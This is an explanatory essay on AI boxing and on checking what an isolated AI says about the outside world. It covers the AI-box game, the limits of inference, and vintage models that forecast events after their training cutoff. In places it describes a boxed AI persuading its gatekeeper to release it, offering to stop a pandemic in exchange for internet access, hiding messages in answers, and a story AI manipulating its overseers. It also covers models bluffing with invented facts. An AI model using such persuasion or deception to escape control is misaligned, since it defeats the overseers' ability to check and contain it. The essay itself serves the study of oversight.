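# Checking what a boxed AI says about the outside world

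## What a boxed AI is and what it means to check its claims

AI boxing means isolating a powerful AI system from the world, except for limited communication with the people in charge of it. LessWrong, a web forum with its own wiki on AI risk, lists two difficulties: keeping the system from interacting with the world, and keeping it from persuading someone to let it out. Most writing on boxing deals with those two. Another difficulty remains even if the AI stays in the box. The people outside want to use what the AI tells them, but much of it concerns a world the AI cannot see, so they have to decide which of its claims to act on.

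### The box, the overseer and the channel

A boxed AI can observe and act on the outside world only by exchanging messages with its overseer, the person or group that reads its messages and decides what to do about them. The overseer can also observe the world without the AI. The link that carries the messages, usually as text, is called the channel.

Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) describes a possible physical box: a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, with no robot arms or other moving parts inside, surrounded by explosives that a willing gatekeeper can set off, and enclosed in a concrete bunker. Armstrong considers physical containment well understood, and expects a well-designed box to leave the AI no way out except through the people it talks to. He is writing about an oracle AI, which he, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define in *Thinking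 inside the box* (2012) as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The literature on boxing usually discusses oracle AIs, but an AI built for another purpose could be boxed just as well.

Overseers can make the channel wide or narrow. Armstrong considers limiting the AI to three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that an attempt to talk its way out would take much longer. Richer answers, such as a probability to three significant figures, would leave more room for hidden messages. But a narrow channel also makes the answers harder to check. A bare "yes" comes without any working the overseer could examine, and the AI could give a long number only piece by piece, over many questions.

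The overseer also cannot keep all information from the AI and still get anything useful from it, because every question carries information about the world it comes from. Armstrong argues that a very capable AI could deduce a great deal from its inputs, and that the overseer would have no way to measure how much they had revealed.

### Degrees of isolation

Boxes also differ in how much the AI inside them knows about the world to begin with. In the loosest kind, the AI has a large stock of data that ends at a cutoff date, and no live connection to the world. A language model running without a search tool is in roughly this position. It may have absorbed much of what people had published by the cutoff, but it has no record of anything since. An overseer who knows the cutoff can therefore tell fairly easily which events the AI can only guess at.

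Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assume a tighter setup, in which the oracle AI draws its background information from a read-only store. If the overseer also curates the store, the AI's knowledge can have gaps in any subject or period. A cautious curator might leave out computer security, human psychology and all of modern politics but include last month's tables of protein structures. The AI would then have recent scientific data but know nothing of some old and famous events.

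The strictest design puts the AI in a simulated world, with its own objects and perhaps its own physics, and gives it little or no data about ours. The AI still has some information about our world, because the choices of the people who designed the simulation leave traces in it. It can do mathematics as well as any other AI, but it cannot form a view about a particular bank because it has no reason to think banks exist. Overseers who want its help with a real problem have to describe the problem, and each description weakens its isolation a little.

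### Four properties of a claim

A boxed AI's claim can have four properties that are easy to confuse. It is true if the world is as the claim describes it. It is well grounded if the AI's data and reasoning support it as strongly as the AI states it. It is honestly stated if the message matches the AI's own estimate. It is checkable if the overseer can find out whether it is true without taking the AI's word for it.

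A claim can be true without being well grounded, or well grounded without being true. An AI with no weather data might report that it is raining in Lisbon this morning and be right by a lucky guess. An AI whose data end in March might report in June that a popular minister is still in office, when she had resigned in May over an unforeseen scandal.

Honesty is separate from both. An AI may honestly report the dose of a drug from its reference table when the table has a misplaced decimal point, and the error could kill someone. Another AI might calculate that a bridge is close to collapse but report that it is sound, because the overseer hoped for that answer. If the calculations were wrong and the bridge is sound, the report is true even though the AI lied.

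Checkability depends on what the overseer can do, not on how good the claim is. If an AI makes up a figure for the height of a church tower, a surveyor can still check it in an afternoon. An AI's estimate of how many more people an epidemic would have killed without a vaccination campaign may be true, well grounded and sincere, but nobody can check it by running the epidemic again without the campaign.

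Of these distinctions, the one between grounds and checkability matters most for the consequences of boxing an AI. The AI's data and reasoning determine whether it has good grounds for a claim, but the overseer needs the right instruments, time and skill to tell whether it does. A more capable AI will have good grounds for more claims, but its overseer may be no better able to recognise them.

### What counts as a check

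A check is a procedure whose result depends on whether the claim is true, not on what the AI says. For example, weighing a parcel checks a claim about its weight. Asking the AI to repeat the claim or describe the tests it ran is not a check, because an AI that makes a false claim can also give a false account of its tests.

Few checks settle a matter outright. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a given result is worth:

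odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false)

Suppose the overseer gives a proposed drug molecule a 1% chance of working, and has a laboratory test that 90% of working molecules and 5% of useless ones pass. A pass multiplies the odds by 18, from 1 to 99 up to 18 to 99, which is a chance of about 15%. The test is a real check, but a pass is still far from proof. If the overseer has the AI's assurance instead of the test, and the AI would give the same assurance whether or not the molecule works, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. The assurance would count as evidence if the overseer had reason to think the AI honest and competent, but that reason would have to come from something other than more assurances.

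A box limits the AI's evidence but not the overseer's. The overseer can read a newspaper, telephone a bank, order a chemical from a supplier or wait until next year and look. The AI can do none of these things, even if it reasons much better than the overseer. Any check on a claim about the outside world therefore depends on the overseer, who either carries it out or hears from someone else who did. The AI can design an experiment and predict the result, but it cannot supply the actual result. It learns the result only if the overseer reports it, and if the report is false, the AI has no instrument of its own to check it with.

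An AI can verify a mathematical calculation without leaving the box, but the overseer cannot rely on that verification without also working through the calculation or running it on a machine the AI does not control.

### Four claims from a sealed AI

How much work the overseer faces varies enormously from claim to claim, as four messages from the same sealed AI can show.

In one message, the AI gives two large numbers and claims they are the prime factors of a number several hundred digits long. The AI needed no data about the outside world to find them, so it could have found them in any of the boxes described above, including the simulated world. To check the claim, the overseer only needs to multiply the two numbers and run a standard test that both are prime.

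In another message, the AI gives the structure of a molecule and claims that it blocks a virus. The AI must have known some chemistry and something about the virus to propose the molecule. The overseer needs a laboratory to check the claim, and must decide exactly what to test for, because a molecule can block the virus and also damage the liver.

The AI might also forecast that a named bank will fail within a year. No one can check the outcome when the AI sends the message, because it hasn't happened yet. The overseer can look at the bank's accounts, which may be more recent than anything in the AI's data, and can wait to see whether the bank fails. But by then it may be too late for the warning to help.

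In the last message, the AI says that a pandemic is coming and promises to stop it if the overseer connects it to the internet. This combines a claim about the world with claims about what the AI can do and what it will do once connected. Epidemiologists can look into the first claim, but the overseer can find out whether the other two are true only by connecting the AI, which would then no longer be boxed.

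### The AI-box game

The best-known attempt to find out what happens between a boxed AI and its overseer is a role-playing game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, devised it in 2002 to settle an argument. His opponents believed they could keep an AI boxed by refusing to release it, whatever it told them. He believed an AI much more intelligent than a human could persuade them through a text terminal to release it.

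In the game, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, the game's name for the overseer. They talk in a private chat for an agreed minimum time, which was at least two hours in the early games. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release words does not count. If the gatekeeper does not let the AI out, the AI player pays a small sum. Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome afterwards unless both agree. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake.

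After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a longer set of rules for future players, and several of them directly affect checking. The gatekeeper may not stall by demanding something that a human player cannot produce. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player may say that here is one, and both players then proceed as though the AI had provided it. The AI player also decides the results of any test, so the gatekeeper cannot simply declare that the cure killed all the patients. The AI player likewise decides what an inspection of the AI's source code shows, and even the history of how people built the AI.

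The gatekeeper also loses other ways of gathering evidence. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the week passes in a single line of chat, and the gatekeeper learns nothing new from the wait. The gatekeeper may present the AI with imagined advice from friends but may not consult real ones. If the AI player plays an honest AI, the gatekeeper cannot know this, and even an outside phone call vouching for the AI's honesty might be another tactic.

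Yudkowsky's rules let the gatekeeper resist in any way, reasonable or not, including by replying that they don't care about the cure or the source code and won't let the AI out. But the AI player decides the result of every test, so the gatekeeper cannot learn whether the AI's claims are true, and no procedure inside the game meets the definition of a check.

*About the AI-Box experiment*, a 2011 LessWrong post, objects to the rule about cures. If whatever the AI claims to provide counts as provided, the AI player can win within seconds by announcing a text so well fitted to the gatekeeper's brain that reading it compels release. In the comments, Oscar Cunningham suggested allowing the AI to produce only what both players agree it could produce. This prevents the instant win, because a gatekeeper who doubts that such a text is possible can reject it. But even if both players agree that a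 superintelligent AI could find a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper still cannot check whether the cure the AI offers works.

Yudkowsky eventually played five games and won three, a result Armstrong also reports. Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, then played three more for stakes in the thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two. Three games are too few to show whether gatekeepers resist harder when they have more to lose. LessWrong mentions another 26 games in which Justin Corwin played the AI, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself. Corwin won many of them, but not all.

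Armstrong takes the three wins as a warning that if a person of ordinary human intelligence can argue his way out, a superintelligent AI should find it easier. But Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", with good reason. There were only five games, one man played the AI in all of them, and he has not published the conversations. Under the 2011 post, one commenter refused to be convinced of anything that happened in a chat he had not seen, and another pointed out that a transcript could be faked too. Outsiders have only the players' word for what happened, which puts them in something like the gatekeeper's position. The 2002 games also took place before the longer rules existed, when the players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum time. Outsiders cannot tell whether Russell or McFadzean tried to test anything they were told.

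The game's full rules prevent checking, so the game tests only persuasion. It can show that some people give in to argument alone, but not how an overseer would do with a laboratory, time and a few colleagues to ask.

Yudkowsky defends the rules by saying that they copy the real predicament. He includes the rule about honesty because he thinks the overseer of a real boxed AI would be equally unable to tell whether it was being honest. He lets the AI player control what a source-code inspection finds because a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its own code and manipulate how its thoughts appear. This is a serious point for claims about the AI itself, since the AI can alter what the overseer would be inspecting.

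This concern is much weaker for the cancer cure. Real patients live outside the box, so their doctors will notice if the cure kills them. Even so, Armstrong warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills", harmful features that the overseer's tests would miss. A trial can be a good check on whether the cure shrinks tumours, but it may reveal nothing about an effect that appears ten years later and that nobody thought to look for.

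The defence therefore holds only for some messages. An overseer who receives the factors of a large number can easily check them by multiplying, and the game's rules would remove that check. But when the message is the promise about the pandemic, the overseer can't test whether the AI can stop it or intends to before making the connection, and on those two points is in the same position as the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's chat room.

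## What a system can infer about a world it cannot observe

Suppose again that an overseer asks in June whether a minister is still in office, and the AI's data end in March, when she was in office. The AI can do better than guess at random, because what was true in March is evidence about June. How much better depends on how relevant its data are to the question and how well it reasons from them.

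### What an educated guess is made of

An educated guess is a probability for an unobserved fact, inferred from older data, general laws and base rates. A base rate is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. If a quarter of that country's ministers leave office in any year, a minister has about a 93% chance (the fourth root of ¾) of lasting another three months. The AI can then adjust for what it knows about this year. If the constitution fixes an election for May, and governments there lose half their elections and every minister leaves after a loss, the chance falls to about 47%.

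How an AI should use old records depends on the question. Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse to the minute from the laws of motion and positions recorded decades earlier, so an AI with old astronomical tables can do the same. For the height of a mountain, the AI can repeat the last recorded figure, because mountains hardly change. For the population of a country, it would do better to extend the trend than to repeat the last census.

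### Knowledge, luck and bluff

The AI's data show that the minister was in office in March, because they include records from that month that would have been different if she had already left. They include no such records for June, so the AI can only estimate whether she was still in office then. If it gives a 93% chance that she was, and she had in fact resigned in May, the estimate was still a good one, since about seven in a hundred such estimates should be wrong. If the AI says without supporting data that she resigned over a forged diploma, and she did, it was right by luck.

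A bluff is a claim the AI makes with more confidence than its evidence supports. For example, the AI might say flatly that the minister is still in office, or quote an invented interview from May. The first claim would be correct 93% of the time, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the AI had enough evidence to be so confident.

A language model's outdated answers are hard to tell from its invented ones by reading them, because it gives both with the same fluency and confidence. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models who led governments, coached teams, chaired organisations or owned companies. When they asked Llama 2, whose training data end in September 2022, who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it gave an outdated answer, naming a former coach. When they asked about the football club NK Lokomotiva, it invented an answer, naming a man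 who appears nowhere in their record of the club's coaches.

Existing methods for spotting errors, which look for signs of uncertainty or falsehood, did little better than chance at flagging outdated facts. Elbadry and colleagues then trained a detector on the models' internal activity. It scored between 0.83 and 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A separate detector distinguished outdated answers from invented ones with scores of 0.89 to 0.99. An overseer who can read an AI's internal activity might therefore be able to distinguish an outdated belief from an invented one, though the models were small and the questions covered only four kinds of fact.

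A model trained on data up to September 2022 has no information about a sacking in 2024, so the detector can't be responding to the sacking itself. It may be responding to a pattern in the older data, such as how often clubs of that kind change coaches.

An overseer who has only the AI's messages should ask for a probability, the data behind it with their dates, and the news that would change it most. For the minister, a useful answer would be "93%, because she held the post in March and a quarter of ministers leave each year. A cabinet reshuffle would lower that to about half." A bluffing AI could invent every part of that answer, but the overseer can check it by looking up the March record and the turnover of ministers, and by searching the newspapers for a reshuffle. Once the outcomes of many such guesses are known, the overseer can also score the probabilities.

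### The information limit

However well an AI reasons, its answers can't contain more information about the world than the data it reasons from. Information theory makes this exact with a quantity called mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures in bits how much learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X on average. Let W be the fact in question, D everything the AI has to go on, including the overseer's messages, and A its answer. If the AI computes A only from D, with or without the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with W, then

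I(W;A) ≤ I(W;D)

This is the data processing inequality. The proof is short. The information that D and A together give about W can be added up in either order:

I(W;D) + I(W;A|D) = I(W;A) + I(W;D|A)

The term I(W;A|D) is the information about W that the answer adds for someone who already has the data. The AI computed the answer from the data alone, so this term is zero. The last term is the information about W that is in the data but missing from the answer. It can't be negative, so I(W;A) can't exceed I(W;D).

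If the overseer tosses a fair coin after the cutoff and keeps the result secret, I(W;D) is zero. Even a superintelligent AI will then call the toss correctly half the time on average, the same rate as a program that always prints "heads". It may still be right about any single toss, because the limit applies to averages. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) states the inequality in plain words: "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it".

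The limit holds only as long as the AI receives no other information. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (2016) proves a converse, that a system which is not computationally isolated must violate some inequality of this kind. A boxed AI is most likely to get outside information from its overseer. If the overseer asks why the minister resigned, the question becomes part of D, and the AI can now be almost certain that she resigned. An overseer who forgets having worded the question that way might think the AI predicted the resignation.

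The inequality limits only what the data contain, so there may be much more to learn from them than people have learned so far. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the standard measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore define a measure of usable information that depends on the reader's methods of prediction and can be increased by computation.

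*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument using AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games better than any human without seeing a human game. Everything it learned followed from the rules, so by the standard measure it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues think that conclusion is clearly wrong.

Weather forecasting shows how badly people can misjudge what their data contain. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. So an overseer can rarely dismiss a surprising claim by arguing that the AI's data couldn't have supported it. The secret coin toss is an easy case because the data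 plainly have no connection with it, but for a claim about chemistry or economics, nobody knows how much relevant information the old data contain.

### How old facts decay

A simple model shows how the information in an old observation runs out. Suppose a border crossing is either open or closed, and each year there is a 10% chance that it switches from one to the other. The AI last saw it open. After one year, the chance that it is open is 90%. After two years it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, because the crossing may have closed and opened again. Each further year shrinks the distance from 50% by a fifth, so after n years the chance is

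½(1 + 0.8ⁿ)

This gives 66% after five years and 55% after ten. The old observation at first carries 1 bit of information about the current state, falling to 0.53 bits after one year, 0.08 after five and less than 0.01 after ten. If the AI has no other relevant data, the inequality means that no method can do better. After ten years, the best possible answer is still "open", which will be right 55% of the time.

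Many facts don't change back once they change. A minister who leaves office usually doesn't return, so if 10% of ministers leave each year, the chance that the same one is still in office falls to 59% after five years and 35% after ten. The AI also has to estimate the rate of change from past data, and a war or a new constitution could make that estimate useless.

Facts go out of date at very different rates. *Warning* (Arbesman, 2010), a newspaper essay, contrasts facts that don't change, such as the height of Mount Everest, with facts that fluctuate constantly, such as the day's temperature or the stock market's closing level. It also describes facts that change slowly enough for people to think of them as fixed, such as the world's population. Arbesman had learned that figure as 6 billion, but it had reached about 6.8 billion by the time he wrote. An AI with an old population figure can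 correct it by extending the trend. It can do much less with an old share price. If the price typically moves 1% a day and daily moves are independent, the typical error in the last known price grows to about 10% after 100 trading days.

An AI needs the date of a fact as well as the fact itself. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained language models on text paired with its date. This improved calibration on later facts, meaning the probabilities the models gave came closer to how often they were right.

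Weather is harder still to predict because it is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they make the forecast useless. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this limits prediction no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. Because the errors grow exponentially, the length of a useful forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of the measurements. If errors double every five days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by five days, and halving it again adds only another five.

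Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its course isn't. For example, a boxed AI with no weather data since March can say how often it rains in Lisbon on a June morning, but not whether it is raining there this morning.

Meteorologists have long put the limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks, but they disagree about it. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make forecasts for 2020 that kept some skill for 33 days. But they found the starting conditions by working backwards from the weather that followed. Their result shows that such conditions exist, and they leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a real forecast. The conditions also worked much less well in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, where they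 cut the error by at most 21%, compared with 86% at ten days in GraphCast.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models usually lack the butterfly effect, in which even the tiniest errors grow very fast. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, rapid motions of the air. When they ran a version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward one hour at a time instead of 24, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and the range of useful forecasts dropped from 9.3 days to 2.0. A month of skill inside such a model may therefore be due more to the model than to the atmosphere. All these forecasts also start from measurements of the weather on a particular day, and a boxed AI has no such measurements for today.

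### "That Alien Message"

The best-known argument that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little data is a short story by Yudkowsky, *That Alien Message* (2008). It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times more common than on ours. One night the stars begin to flicker, with one change every second, each making a star exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as binary digits. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 of them, and the flickering stops for ten years.

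Researchers find that the digits form a grid that looks like a projection of objects in a space with more dimensions than ours. They use a second grid to work out how the objects move, and have to correct their equations when they see a third. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Much later, they conclude that their universe is a simulation run by slower, less intelligent beings. They study these beings' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and use their laboratories to build machines. All this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the beings outside.

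In the argument behind the story, Yudkowsky assumes that scientists use their data very wastefully, and that even Einstein came nowhere near the most that could be done with what he had. He also claims that the laws of physics are not very complicated, and that mathematicians can work out the necessary mathematics before anyone has a use for it. Bernhard Riemann, for instance, developed his geometry long before Einstein needed it for general relativity, his theory of gravity. Yudkowsky concludes that a powerful enough mind could identify the right laws as candidates before it had much evidence for them.

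Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limits what anyone can deduce, but he thinks the limit is far higher than people imagine. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. At one halving per bit, 20 bits could narrow a million equally likely hypotheses to one, and a single uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains over seven million bits. His ideal reasoner is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates on all the data. It would need infinite computing power.

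From these premises he concludes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It would be directly considering the theory "as a hypothesis", though perhaps not favoring it over Newton's. If it saw how a blade of grass bends, it might guess the theory from the first frame. The story also adds a premise about control, that an AI that thinks far faster and better than its overseers would be in the same position relative to them as the story's humans are to the beings outside.

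The researchers in the story can test each theory on the next grid. The AI with the webcam lacks this advantage because it has seen only three frames and has no fourth to test its theory on.

### The falling apple

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top after three frames, and would give general relativity a fairly high probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal admits that the passage might only mean that the AI would invent the equations, but a monkey at a typewriter could write those down too, and he cares whether the AI could use what it had learned.

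He grants that the first few frames would teach the AI a lot. From two pictures of a slightly rotating apple, it could work out that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and from three it could begin to think about acceleration. After that, new frames quickly become less informative. Once the AI has seen 20 frames of an apple falling at a constant acceleration, the 21st adds almost nothing.

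The frames contain almost no trace of masses attracting each other. Under Newton's law, two apples attract each other, but on a webcam they fall side by side without visibly drawing together. The force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which in ten seconds would move each apple little more than a nanometre. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small, which doesn't affect his argument.) A gentle breeze would push the apples billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

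Many other theories fit the frames equally well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. General relativity implies that no experiment in a small enough room can distinguish the spaceship from a planet's gravity. The same observations can fit several incompatible theories, which philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by data. By Bayes' rule, if two theories make the frames equally probable, seeing the frames doesn't change the odds between them.

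An AI that reasons as Yudkowsky imagines would favour the simpler theory. titotal thinks this counts against Newton's theory, which can explain the apple's fall only if there is an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple. Yudkowsky's side can fairly reply that any sensible observer would expect the world to extend beyond the picture. The AI could even have a reason to prefer Newton's inverse-square law, because an influence that spreads evenly in three dimensions weakens with the square of the distance. But a complete explanation of the pixels must also describe the camera, the light and the planet, which makes it far longer than the law of gravity alone.

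General relativity would be even harder to infer from the frames. The evidence that led physicists to prefer it to Newton's theory included a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which took centuries of telescope observations to measure, and the bending of starlight near the Sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree, which they photographed during an eclipse. The frames would show neither effect. titotal also reveals that his pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics, whose code included neither theory of gravity. An AI in a simulated world could likewise mistake its surroundings for the real world and infer laws that hold only inside the simulation.

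Yudkowsky may well be right that general relativity would be on the AI's list of hypotheses. But titotal is more convincing about what the AI could do with that list, since three frames of video give it almost no reason to pick general relativity over the others. If an overseer asked it to predict Mercury's orbit, its answer would depend on which theory it found simplest.

### Starting with a civilisation's text

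The best reply to titotal is that nobody is likely to build an AI that has seen only three frames, and he says himself that a real one would be nowhere near as constrained. A system trained on a civilisation's books, papers and websites can read Newton, Einstein, Cavendish's measurements and the records of Mercury's orbit, so it doesn't need to deduce gravity from an apple. Thousands of people have already isolated the variables, built the instruments and recorded the results. The AI can start from those results, and may see connections between some that no single scientist has read together.

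That also makes the story's ending more plausible in one respect. The humans in it have to work out their watchers' psychology from scratch, whereas an AI trained on human text starts with a huge record of how people think, argue and make mistakes. Heninger and Johnson think it likely, but unproven, that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. But an AI may be able to persuade someone of one thing without predicting everything they will do.

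A system that has read everything is still limited by the information it has, but how much this limits it depends heavily on the question. A large library contains so much about the laws of nature and events before the cutoff that reasoning may be the main obstacle to answering questions about them. The same library contains no information about how a secret coin toss landed yesterday.

Underdetermination is a problem again once the AI goes beyond what people have measured. Suppose it proposes a molecule unlike any that chemists have tested, and the published results fit two theories of how the liver would break it down, one of which implies that the molecule is poisonous. A very intelligent AI might be the first to notice that the theories disagree, but only an experiment outside the box could show which one is right.

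## How well models guess events after their data ends

To grade a sealed system's guesses about later events, researchers need to know the outcomes without the system having access to them. Vintage language models come closest to meeting this condition. They are trained only on text written before a chosen historical date, and researchers can look up what happened afterward. If a model's data end in 1930, researchers can immediately compare its guesses with almost a century of outcomes.

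### A model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released Talkie in April 2026 and describe it in *Introducing talkie* as the largest vintage model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The text was all meant to date from before 1931 and includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Talkie's makers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

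Talkie is much weaker than a current model, partly because its library is poor. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every page had to be scanned. In one experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones. We therefore can't tell from Talkie's failures what a stronger AI would miss with the same library.

The Decoder's article *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes some of Talkie's predictions. For 2026, Talkie predicted a Europe of a billion people, crossed by iron railways, with steamships taking ten days from London to New York. Europe has about 750 million people. The ten-day crossing was out of date before Talkie's data ended, since the liner *Bremen* crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. A model trained on many decades of text can easily give answers that fit an earlier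 decade than the one in which its data ends.

Talkie predicted that there would be no second world war, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Its answer also mentioned "smouldering animosities" in Europe and listed China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. Japan invaded Manchuria nine months after the cutoff, and Italy took part in the invasion of Yugoslavia in 1941. These warnings are less impressive than they look, because newspapers had reported on both quarrels throughout the 1920s. The answer also included a warning that a spark might start a fire at any moment, which makes it hard to count as wrong whatever happened, and nobody can score it because it included no probability.

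### What surprise measures

Levine and colleagues also tried something more systematic. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from "On This Day", a *New York Times* feature, and measured how surprising Talkie found each one. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a description gives the probability of the whole text, and from that comes a measure called bits per byte:

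bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the description) ÷ length of the description in bytes

In English, a byte is about one letter. If a model gives a 100-letter description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the score is 120 bits divided by 100 bytes, or 1.2 bits per byte. Dividing by the length makes short and long descriptions comparable. A higher score means the model gave the description a lower probability for its length.

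Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930. The rise was especially marked for the 1950s and 1960s, and then the curve levelled off.

A rise like this might only mean that recent events are harder for any model to predict word by word. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested this by including a modern model in the comparison. The paper's own vintage model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. The paper measured each model's surprise at descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, which run from 1700 to 2025. Each description included the year. TypewriterLM's surprise began to rise around its cutoff and ended up at a higher level, and other vintage models showed the same pattern around their own cutoffs. Surprise stayed flat for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model whose training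 data probably covered all the events, and was even slightly lower for recent ones.

The comparison is good evidence that the vintage models really are cut off. It is much weaker evidence of how well they forecast, because a description can be surprising for reasons unrelated to the event. Its probability is roughly the probability of the event multiplied by the probability of those particular words if the event happens. Suppose a model from 1930 gave a moon landing by 1970 one chance in four. That would be a remarkable forecast, and the event would add only 2 bits of surprise. But the words "Apollo", "Armstrong" and "lunar module" might add another 60. A model that gave the landing one chance in a thousand would get about 70 bits in total, compared with 62 for the first model, so most of both scores would come from the vocabulary.

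Style also affects how well a model does. Luo and colleagues took questions from a multiple-choice test of common sense and rewrote them in the prose of around 1800, keeping to timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. They measured accuracy, not surprise, but familiar prose probably also lowers a model's surprise.

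Liu (2026) tested *Lüshi-1840*, a Chinese vintage model, on chronicles that historians compiled after the cutoff but that describe the years before and after it in much the same way. The model's surprise, measured relative to a modern model's, was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But the rise began decades before 1840, and the court records that make up much of the model's recent material stop in 1820. When Liu trained smaller models with and without later court records, adding the records cut the rise from 33% to 16%. The curve therefore depends on how much training text the model had about each period, and it doesn't mark a single cutoff year.

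A fairer test of foresight would give the model two descriptions that differ only in the outcome, one true and one false, and compare the probabilities it assigns them. Unfamiliar words would then lower both probabilities equally. It is simpler to ask the model for a probability directly, as researchers do with current models.

### When memory looks like foresight

A right answer shows foresight only if the model hadn't already read it. Temporal leakage is information from after the cutoff that reaches a model and makes memory look like foresight. Levine and colleagues found it in Talkie when they asked who was president of the United States in 1936. Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the office in 1932, and listed some of the laws he had signed. They had filtered the training text with a program that looks for anachronisms, but it missed some. The 13-billion-parameter version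 also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its list of flashpoints is therefore even less impressive, because it failed to predict the war even though it may have picked up traces of it from the training text.

Later information gets into old text in many ways. An old book may carry a modern preface, or a library may have catalogued it under the wrong year. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the catalogue dated by their first issue. Liu's first attempt had worse errors because its program dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. It assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting model was supposed to have no information from after 1840,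 but when given a list of emperors' reigns up to that year, it began to write the name of the next reign, which started in 1851.

Training a vintage model to hold a conversation can also expose it to modern influence. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, points out that the chat version of Talkie relied on modern models for this training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in practice conversations. Levine and colleagues accept that this inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period.

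To measure how much later information had leaked into several vintage models, Luo and colleagues asked them about 1,744 events. Under lenient marking, the chat version of Talkie showed knowledge of 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For one chat version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20% and 0.6%. These leaks are small, but TypewriterLM's low figure is only partly reassuring because the model also failed to recall four-fifths of the events before its cutoff. It may contain later information that the questions didn't bring out.

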